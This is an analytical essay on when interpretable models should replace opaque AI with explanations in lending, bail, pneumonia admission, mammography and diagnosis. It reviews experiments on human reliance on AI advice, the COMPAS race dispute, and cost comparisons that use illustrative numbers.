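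Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. They measured faithfulness on a scale from −1 to 1 by checking whether replacing the inputs with high scores changed the output most. They also made small changes to each file and measured how much the explanation changed. The table gives the range of average results across groups of models, for cases that every model got right.

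| Method | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Instability (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Pereira and colleagues didn't compare the explanations with each other directly, but the methods must often have disagreed, because identical explanations would have earned identical scores. LIME's explanations were fairly stable but the least faithful, so getting the same explanation twice doesn't prove it is right. LIME also tended to be less faithful in cases that all the models got wrong, where a user most needs an accurate explanation.

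Feature ablation's lead is not enough reason to choose it. The lead is partly an artefact, because the test and the method both work by replacing inputs. On a second test of faithfulness, which replaced inputs in order of importance, the three methods scored about the same. LIME and SHAP might also have done better with other settings. Each explanation used only 200 altered files, although the datasets had 93 inputs on average and one had 1,776.

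The bank can run similar tests on its own network. For 500 refused applicants, it could replace the two inputs named as the main reasons with typical values and rerun the network. If this lowers the estimated risk no more than replacing two random inputs does, the explanations have failed. The bank could also run two explanation methods and count how often they agree on the main reasons. For a stricter test, it could train a copy of the network on data that marks everyone whose account number ends in 7 as a defaulter, then check whether the explanations mention the account number. If they miss such an obvious flaw, the method is unlikely to find flaws the bank didn't plant.

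Counterfactual explanations need much less testing, since the bank can confirm each one by running the network once. But even a fully accurate explanation of the network may not help the loan officer who reads it.

### Following good advice and overruling bad advice

Researchers who study how people use AI advice often aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Buijsman describes several experiments in which an accurate AI did not improve decisions because people either followed its wrong advice (overreliance) or rejected its right advice (underreliance).

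In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the answer of an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, and could then change their own. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5 percent of the time without the AI and 53.9 percent with it, and that they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements with the AI. These figures are hard to reconcile, because switching in a random 28 percent of disagreements should have closed 28 percent of the 30.5-point gap between people and the AI, raising their accuracy to about 64 percent. Perhaps people were unusually bad at choosing when to switch, or perhaps the percentages don't all describe the same group. In either case, when they disagreed with a far more accurate AI, they usually rejected its advice.

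Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake in a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He had 181 of them assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate, and also spent less time and clicked less. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate AI but worse with the more accurate one.

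Telling people how accurate an AI is does little to correct this. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. Buijsman concludes that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

He also describes a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola that is more favourable to explanations. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when it started making more mistakes. The people who had relied on it most at first suffered most from this. Explanations seem to have kept the others more alert, though people could solve these puzzles themselves.

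### When checking is easy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to check, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did better, but they also did better when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence in them, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is consistent, although Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, which makes a pattern easier to find.

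They contrast two explanations that look alike. An AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone who trusts the encyclopaedia can be sure of the answer after reading that sentence. Another AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is a plausible reason for the classification, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words will accept the mistake. Catching it requires reading the whole review, which makes the AI unnecessary.

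Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people to test a related idea, that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the chance that it is wrong. They suspected that explanations had failed in earlier studies because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

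Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were 50 squares wide and took a long time to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A list of directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and people who got it accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

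People can check a highlighted path through a maze by looking for walls that block it, just as they can check the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them. In both cases, they don't have to find the answer themselves. Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. If people had to say which of three exits was nearest, Fok and Weld expect that highlighting a path to one of them would help little, because people would also have to measure the distance to the other two. An employer has the same problem when a program recommends one of 200 applicants as the best and explains only that applicant's strengths.

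For loans and bail, chance also affects the outcome. If two applicants with identical files get the same advice and only one repays, by the usual definition it was appropriate to follow the advice in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would instead call it appropriate to follow the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right given what is known at the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds that researchers still use several definitions, with little evidence on which are valid across fields.

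Their thesis also makes fidelity less important than Rudin thinks, at least for a single decision. If an explanation lets someone confirm the answer, it doesn't matter whether the AI reached the answer that way. But a lender still needs a faithful explanation, because the law requires it to give the reasons that actually counted against the applicant.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

Replacing the network with a points table would ensure that the explanation matches the model, but people might still misjudge when to rely on it. In the largest experiments on this, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated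 them, for example by adding 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. The model used either two facts or eight.

People who could see how the two-fact model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-fact black box did, even though the model's estimates were usually better than their own.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added 350,000 dollars for the third bathroom. People who could see the calculation corrected the price less than people with a black box did, even though seeing it should have made the error easy to notice. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the American average, gave the same result.

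Two further experiments suggest that the likely cause was too much information. When people estimated the prices before seeing the model, those who could see its calculation corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation practically disappeared. A bank could copy both measures cheaply by having officers record an opinion before they see the model and by flagging files with rare combinations of facts.

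The participants were members of the public doing a short task online, and a loan officer who uses the same table every day would probably learn its weak points. But the bank can't assume that officers will catch a table's mistakes just because they can read it.

### Combining the results of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

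Whether people and an AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people managed 55 percent, and people with the AI reached 69 percent. They would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In a bird identification task, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time, and together they reached 90 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

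This is a problem for the idea of having a person check an AI's reasons, because organisations mostly want an AI where it predicts better than their staff, which is where the staff are least likely to improve on its predictions.

The 2024 review mostly covered systems other than generative AI. The same three researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. As in the earlier review, people with an AI did better on average than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat that result as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so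 their findings apply better to a chatbot than to a credit model.

Explanations could produce such gains just by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, so it is important to check separately whether they help people catch its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

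What people look at may matter more than whether they get an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. The links were weak, and people may have turned to the evidence because they distrusted the AI. But the result fits Fok and Weld's view, because evidence gives people something to check the answer against.

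### Can people check the reasons they see?

Robbins's redundancy argument, the demand for explicable AI, and much of the case for interpretable models all depend on the assumption that someone who knows which considerations are acceptable can use an explanation to check a decision. The experiments suggest that this is only partly true.

A person can often see that a reason is unacceptable. Robbins's lending employee needs no special skill to overturn a refusal based on skin colour. But most of an AI's mistakes don't come with such clearly unacceptable reasons. The employee would approve a refusal based on high debts and low income, even though some of the applicants refused for those reasons would have repaid. To identify them, he would have to know more than which considerations are relevant. The experiments show that people shown plausible reasons often accept wrong answers.

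Robbins argues that a good explanation gives people control but makes the AI redundant. If people usually can't tell from the reasons whether the decision is right, the AI isn't redundant, but nobody has the control that was supposed to make it acceptable. The case for using an opaque model with explanations is then weaker than he supposed.

Buijsman defends explanations by arguing that current methods don't produce real understanding. People who see input scores or counterfactuals are generally no better at predicting what the model will do next, so their failure to catch its mistakes is weak evidence of what a good explanation could achieve. He cites the maze experiments as a sign that explanations designed for the task can work. But the apartment experiments count against his argument, because people understood the two-fact model better, by the measure he proposes, and this didn't help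 them notice when it was wrong.

However, participants in these experiments rarely knew anything that the AI didn't. A loan officer may know why an applicant moved, and the points table shows how many points the applicant lost for moving. None of the experiments above tested how well people use reasons to add a missing fact like this. They also didn't test whether a refused applicant can use reasons to appeal, or whether experts can find a model's faults by reading all of it before anyone uses it. The bank's case for the points table should rest more on these uses than on the hope that an officer will spot mistakes in file after file.

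### A trial with loan officers

The bank can test how its own officers respond by giving them old loans they haven't seen, with known outcomes, including some the network got wrong. Some officers decide without help, some see the network's advice, and some see the advice with explanations. The bank should count the results separately for loans the network got right and loans it got wrong. These invented results are for 200 loans, and the network judged 160 of them correctly.

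| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | | | 140 of 200 |
| Officers with advice | 136 of 160 | 16 of 40 | 152 of 200 |
| Officers with advice and explanations | 147 of 160 | 12 of 40 | 159 of 200 |
| Network alone | | | 160 of 200 |

The explanations made officers agree with the network more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The number of correct decisions rose from 152 to 159, as the last column shows, but officers who saw the explanations let through 28 of the network's 40 mistakes, compared with 24 for those who saw only its advice. If the bank employs the officers to catch the network's mistakes, the explanations made them worse at that job, even though they made more correct decisions overall.

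Officers could not have caught some of those 40 mistakes, because the borrower lost a job a year later. The bank should therefore add files with errors that a careful officer could find, such as a settled bill recorded as unpaid or an income with a digit missing. If officers with explanations find more of these errors without rejecting much more good advice, the explanations are useful for catching them.

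If they don't, the bank can test other ways of presenting the advice, such as asking for the officer's own decision first or putting the relevant documents next to each reason. It should again count both kinds of mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures that forced people to think harder, such as a delay before they could see the AI's explanation, reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more of the advice that was right.

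## Choosing a model for loans, bail and diagnosis

An organisation that has measured how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model still has to decide whether the loss matters. That depends on how large it is, how much harm each extra mistake does, whether the organisation owes people reasons for its decisions, and who can check the model's output. The answers differ for loans, bail and medical diagnosis, and so does the choice of model.

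### Loans: what a gap costs

A bank owes refused applicants reasons, because the law requires it and because applicants can't contest how the bank weighed the facts if they don't know how it weighed them. On the FICO loan data, interpretable models predicted as well as opaque ones. Newer opaque models may predict better, so the bank should decide how much accuracy it would give up to use an interpretable model.

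A gap of one percentage point over 10,000 applicants means 100 more wrong decisions. Their cost depends on the type of mistake. The applicant in the earlier example would repay her loan of 10,000 euros in 48 payments of 240 euros, which includes 1,520 euros in interest. Suppose 700 euros of that interest would be profit, and that a borrower who defaults costs the bank 5,000 euros. The bank loses 70,000 euros if all 100 extra mistakes are refusals of reliable borrowers, 500,000 if they are all loans to people who default, and 285,000, or 2,850 per mistake, if they are split evenly.

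The points table also saves money. Suppose the network would cost the bank 150,000 euros a year more than the table, mostly to produce explanations, test them and handle disputes about them. At an average of 2,850 euros per mistake, the table is cheaper overall if it makes up to 52 more mistakes a year than the network, a gap of roughly half a percentage point. In the earlier test on 10,000 old loans, the table led to 12 more defaults and 12 more refusals of people who repaid. Those 24 mistakes would cost 68,400 euros, so a bank that cared only about money should choose the table.

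With the same 150,000 euros in savings and 10,000 applicants a year, the answer depends on the size of the loan. These costs are invented too.

| Product | Average cost of a mistake | Gap above which the network is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Phone contract | 100 euros | 15 points |
| Loan of 10,000 euros | 2,850 euros | 0.53 points |
| Mortgage | 30,000 euros | 0.05 points |

A phone company would need an enormous gain in accuracy to justify using a neural network, but for mortgages, five fewer mistakes a year would be enough.

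The calculation so far covers only the bank's interests. The 1,000 refused applicants, out of 10,000, also benefit from reasons they can check, even if they would have defaulted. If the bank values those reasons at 200 euros a person, the table gains another 200,000 euros and remains the better choice up to a gap of about 1.2 points. At a gap of three points, the table's mistakes would cost 855,000 euros, or 705,000 after the savings. The reasons would then have to be worth 705 euros to each refused applicant, and many applicants might prefer to have that amount in cash. A wrongful refusal also costs the applicant more than the 700 euros the bank loses, since she may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Including her loss makes accuracy more valuable.

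Tests on old loans also don't measure what officers can add when they see an applicant's points and know, for instance, why she moved. So for ordinary consumer loans, the bank should use the points table unless a fair test shows that it is at least a percentage point less accurate than the opaque model. The choice is harder for mortgages, because mistakes cost more and an unexplained refusal does more harm.

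### Bail and parole: 137 questions or three rules

Some American judges use COMPAS scores in deciding who must wait for trial in jail, and some parole boards use them in deciding who may leave prison early. ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), and Rudin, Wang and Coker, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), investigated how well these scores work and what they depend on.

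COMPAS starts with a questionnaire that supplies 137 facts about the defendant. Many concern past offences, but one is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software combines the answers into scales, such as history of violence, and adds these up using weights. It also adjusts for the defendant's age now and at first arrest, then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, published this outline but not the weights.

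Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that an algorithm found in less than a minute, using data from Broward County in Florida:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

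She reports that these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of mistake on the Broward data. Matching COMPAS is not a high standard. In ProPublica's figures for the same county, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65 percent, counting medium and high scores as predictions of arrest. Predicting no arrest for every defendant would have been right 55 percent of the time.

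COMPAS is not a machine learning model, so matching its accuracy doesn't prove that three rules can match the best opaque model. Rudin and colleagues support that claim with other studies, covering several datasets, in which interpretable models predicted re-arrest as well as opaque ones did.

The rules are also easy to criticise. They predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record, and a judge may well think it wrong to jail someone for his age and sex. COMPAS also gives young people higher scores, but a judge who sees a score of 7 can't tell how much of it is due to age.

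### How often forms contain mistakes

The more facts someone has to enter, the more likely a mistake becomes. COMPAS needs at least 130 entries. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73). About 37 percent would contain two or more, which is far fewer than Rudin and colleagues suggest when they say this error rate could put several mistakes on almost every form. The three-rule model needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so about 3 percent of its forms would contain a mistake.

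These figures overstate the short model's advantage, because each of its entries matters more. One wrong answer out of 137 may not change a COMPAS score, but a wrong number of prior offences can easily reverse the short model's prediction. Rudin and colleagues describe, for example, a Californian case in which someone entered too short a criminal record into a simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before his trial.

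However, mistakes in a simple system are easier to prove. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after a wrong entry on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only afterwards, and couldn't get the decision changed because, without the formula, he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. With the three rules, he could have corrected the entry and worked out the new prediction in his head.

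COMPAS's 65 percent accuracy was measured on real forms, so it already reflects any typing errors in them. Those errors therefore don't give the three rules a further advantage in accuracy, although COMPAS might do slightly better with perfect data entry. The stronger complaint is that two people with identical records can receive different scores because a clerk mistyped one person's form.

### The dispute over race

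ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not re-arrested who had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share of those re-arrested who had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who were re-arrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

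ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disagreed. It used a definition of fairness closer to the measure in the bottom row, under which a score should mean about the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

No realistic model could satisfy both sides, because police re-arrested 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones. To see why, imagine two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 later arrests in group A and 400 in group B. A model identifies 60 percent of the people later arrested in each group, and 60 percent of its predictions of arrest are correct. In group A it correctly predicts 300 arrests and wrongly predicts 200, so it is wrong about 40 percent of the 500 people who stay out of trouble. In group B it correctly predicts 240 and wrongly predicts 160, which is 27 percent of 600. The model treats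 the groups alike by Northpointe's standard and unequally by ProPublica's. (Arrests aren't the same as crimes, either. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the data make them look riskier than they are.)

ProPublica also used a statistical model to compare defendants of different races who were alike in age, sex, criminal record and later arrests. Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues reply that ProPublica handled age badly. COMPAS's documentation describes a score that falls by the same amount with each year of age, but when Rudin and colleagues plotted the lowest scores at each age, they found a curve instead of a straight line. Each year lowered the score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. After they subtracted this effect, knowing a defendant's race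 barely helped predict the rest of the score. With one method, it reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506.

Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a linear relationship with age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Their objection still largely holds because the groups are so broad. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old count as the same age, and the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore be an effect of age. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm their own account without the formula.

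Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a separate mistake in ProPublica's two-year data, which included some re-arrested people who should have been left out. This makes re-arrest look more common than it was and affects the bottom row of the table, but hardly changes the top two.

Switching to an interpretable model wouldn't end the argument about fairness. Rudin and colleagues tested a single rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Among people who were not re-arrested, it was wrong about Black defendants roughly ten percentage points more often than about white ones. The gap was about twice as large for COMPAS, and also for a model that used both age and prior offences. If a rule is published, people can at least argue about whether age should count, rather than spending years arguing about whether race does, as they did with COMPAS.

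A court therefore has no good reason to prefer COMPAS. The court owes defendants an explanation, the secret formula isn't visibly more accurate, and both the judge and the defence could check the result of a short public model. The court might also decide to use no prediction at all, because if the three rules are right about as often as COMPAS, they are wrong about roughly 3,500 people in every 10,000. Each mistake can mean months in jail for someone harmless or a new crime by someone released.

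### Pneumonia and the patients with asthma

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from similar data produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The original researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, judged the networks too risky to use, and chose logistic regression instead.

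An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that 6 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care, and that 20 percent would die at home. A network that predicts 6 percent will score well on old records, because those patients had intensive care. But if a hospital relied on that prediction to send 1,000 such patients home, 140 more would die than with intensive care.

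Caruana's group later trained an additive model, an EBM, on records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly above a random forest's 0.85. Doctors could see the effect of asthma in the model and remove it without rebuilding the rest. Reading the model could therefore save lives even if no patient ever asked for an explanation.

Opaque medical models have taken similar shortcuts. Rudin mentions a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays, which describes the machine and not the patient's lungs. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, discusses a commercial program for predicting sepsis. A 2021 investigation found that it relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as having ordered a test for it. Investigators found both problems without an interpretable model, but someone has to think of looking for such faults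 in an opaque model, whereas a doctor reading the pneumonia model would come across asthma anyway.

### Interpretable models for mammograms

For images, the main interpretable option is a network that compares new images with earlier ones. Alina Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, built one for breast lumps in 2021. It might classify a lump's edge as spiky because the edge resembles a spiky one in an earlier image, and a radiologist can look at both. The team found that it classified edges no less accurately than an opaque network trained on the same data.

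A later comparison did find a loss of accuracy. Mirai is an opaque network that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer from her mammograms. In 2024, Jon Donnelly and colleagues, again including Rudin, published AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's early layers but replaces its later stages with a comparison of the left and right breasts. A radiologist can see where the two breasts differ most. For predicting cancer within a year, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 and Mirai's was 0.84. This means that in 100 pairs of women, where one woman in each pair would develop cancer within a year, AsymMirai would give that woman the higher risk score in about 79 pairs and Mirai in about 84.

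A hospital that chose AsymMirai would lose some accuracy and still get only part of the model's reasoning. A radiologist can't follow how the early layers turn pixels into the features the model compares.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for using opaque AI in medicine comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 Swedish women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them spot cancers.

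Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. These percentages exclude cancers still undiscovered at the end of follow-up. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so the gain didn't come from more false alarms. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

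Gommers and colleagues also give the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings. Readers can use these figures to work out what happened to every 10,000 women.

| Per 10,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Total found | 79.5 | 67.2 |

Screening with AI found about 14 more cancers, but only about two fewer appeared between screenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the 14 would probably have gone undetected for longer without AI. Finding them early may have saved some women's lives, but other women may have been treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. The trial gives good grounds for using the AI, though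 the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent overstates how many dangerous cancers the old method missed.

The trial compared radiologists working with and without AI. It didn't include an interpretable model, so it can't show that the AI had to be opaque. If an interpretable system found 10 more cancers per 10,000 women than double reading does, compared with 14 more for the opaque AI, a programme that screened 100,000 women would find 40 fewer cancers by choosing the interpretable system. To justify that choice, the hospital would need to show that seeing the system's reasons improved care in some other way.

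The women would gain little from knowing the reasons for the AI's result. If a radiologist suspects cancer, further scans and a biopsy can settle the question. Under the old method, a woman with a clear result didn't learn why two radiologists had seen nothing. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram, so the AI never clears anyone by itself. On this evidence, a hospital should use the AI, while checking that it works equally well on the hospital's own patients and equipment.

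### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested AI on a much more open-ended task. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as the answers come in.

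*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) tests an AI on published cases rather than real patients. The AI starts with a short summary of a case that doesn't give away the diagnosis. When it asks a question or orders a test, a second program gives it the answer or result from the case report, or makes up a realistic one if the report has none. A third program scores the final diagnosis against the correct one from 1 to 5, and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

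EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

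In 100 of the very hard cases, MAI-DxO would correctly diagnose 47 more patients than a physician with reference materials. But the journal publishes these cases as puzzles, and few patients resemble them. The physicians also worked alone, although a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should show more about whether the system improves care.

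The reported comparison was with physicians, not with an interpretable model, and it is hard to think of an interpretable model that could compete. A points table needs a fixed list of inputs, but much of the skill in diagnosis is deciding what to find out next. MAI-DxO does leave a readable record of its questions and tests. A doctor can read it and object that the AI ignored a fever, say, but can't be sure that the record shows what produced the diagnosis.

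The doctor may not need to know that, because a diagnosis is often easier to check than to find. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the journal's cases end with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology, such as examining a tissue sample. If the AI suggests a rare infection that nobody had considered, the doctor can order the test for it and treat the patient based on the result. This doesn't always work, because some illnesses have no decisive test and some patients can't wait for a result. But if the Boston study goes well, hospitals will have good reason to use such a system to suggest diagnoses for doctors to confirm.

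### Why the answers differ

| Decision | Accuracy lost with an interpretable model | Who can check a single result | Choice on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan | Little or none on the FICO data | Officer and applicant, if they see the points | Points table, unless the gap exceeds about a point |
| Bail | None compared with COMPAS | Judge and defence, if the rules are public | Short public model, or none |
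| Admission for pneumonia | None compared with a random forest | Doctors, but too late for someone wrongly sent home | Additive model that doctors have corrected |
| Reading mammograms | None in one comparison, some in another | Radiologist, then biopsy | Opaque AI with a radiologist |
| Very hard diagnosis | No known rival | Doctor, where a test exists | Opaque AI as an adviser, if hospital trials succeed |

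These differences depend mainly on whether a biopsy or another test can confirm the result. No test can show that a defendant would have committed a crime if released, so a court has to rely on the reasons. The stakes don't explain the differences, since a missed cancer is at least as serious as a refused loan. Criminal records and loan files also suit interpretable models better than mammograms do, because they are short lists of meaningful facts.

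Someone who holds the reliability view and someone who thinks people have a right to reasons could both accept every choice in the table, but they would disagree if the numbers changed. Suppose a new opaque model were five percentage points more accurate at predicting re-arrest than the three rules. Among 10,000 defendants it would make 500 fewer mistakes, and perhaps 250 of those would have put harmless people in jail. A defender of reliability would find it hard to justify jailing those 250 people so that the court can give its reasons. Someone who believes in a right to reasons would point to the perhaps 4,000 people the court still detained, who could not find out why the model rated them as dangerous or argue that it was wrong.

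For loans, the two sides would disagree about whether to put a price on reasons at all. A defender of reliability can accept 200 euros per refused applicant as a rough estimate of what reasons are worth, and switch to the network once the gap in accuracy costs more than that. Someone who agrees with Vredenburgh that people have a right to represent their own interests would object that a more accurate network might make loans cheaper for everyone the bank accepts without helping the woman it refuses.

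The two sides also draw different lessons from the pneumonia case. A defender of reliability can say the researchers asked the wrong question. The hospital needed to know who would survive at home, which a proper trial would have tested, but the old records could only show who had survived with the usual treatment. The other side can answer that such a trial would have meant sending asthma patients home to see how many died. The researchers found the problem without a trial because they could read one of the models.

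## What to do when no interpretable model is good enough

Suppose a city gives hardship grants of 1,000 euros, and people apply by describing their situation in a letter. The city receives 12,000 letters a year. Each takes a caseworker half an hour, so the city's two caseworkers can get through only about 6,400. A large language model could process all 12,000 in an afternoon, but nobody could follow how it reached its answers. No interpretable model does the same job. A points table, for example, can't take a letter as input. The grants matter a great deal to people who can't pay their rent, so the city owes reasons to anyone it refuses.

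### Refusing to use the model

The city could leave every decision to its caseworkers. Anyone they refused could then ask a person for reasons, as Robbins's argument requires. But 5,600 people a year would get no answer unless the city hired two more caseworkers. At 60,000 euros each, they would cost 10 euros per letter, which seems reasonable for decisions that someone can explain.

Refusing to use an opaque model does much more harm where people do the task badly. In Microsoft's study, physicians got most of the very hard cases wrong, so a hospital that rejected AI advice might leave some patients undiagnosed. Buijsman thinks a strict demand for explanations goes too far. He points out that nobody can yet explain AI outputs properly, so the demand would currently rule out AI in all high-risk settings.

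The case for refusing to use an opaque system is strongest when the system is also unreliable. In *Beyond Explainability: The Case for AI Validation*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) defend using well-tested opaque systems, but say that some unreliable ones may have to be prohibited because people can't diagnose their faults.

If the city refuses, it does without the AI, but not for the reason Robbins gave. The caseworkers judge each letter themselves, and they may be no better able than before to write down their judgment as rules.

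### Leaving the refusals to people

Buijsman would keep the opaque model but change how it is used, so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. He is most wary of systems that output the decision itself and leave an employee only to agree or disagree.

An experiment Buijsman describes suggests why. Consultants at BCG worked on business problems, some of them with the language model GPT-4, which missed information about the context. Those who used GPT-4 gave answers 23 percent worse than the answers of those who worked alone. A short training in how to use it widened the gap to 29 percent, compared with 16 percent for users without training. Buijsman thinks the consultants probably copied GPT-4's answers with less thought of their own.

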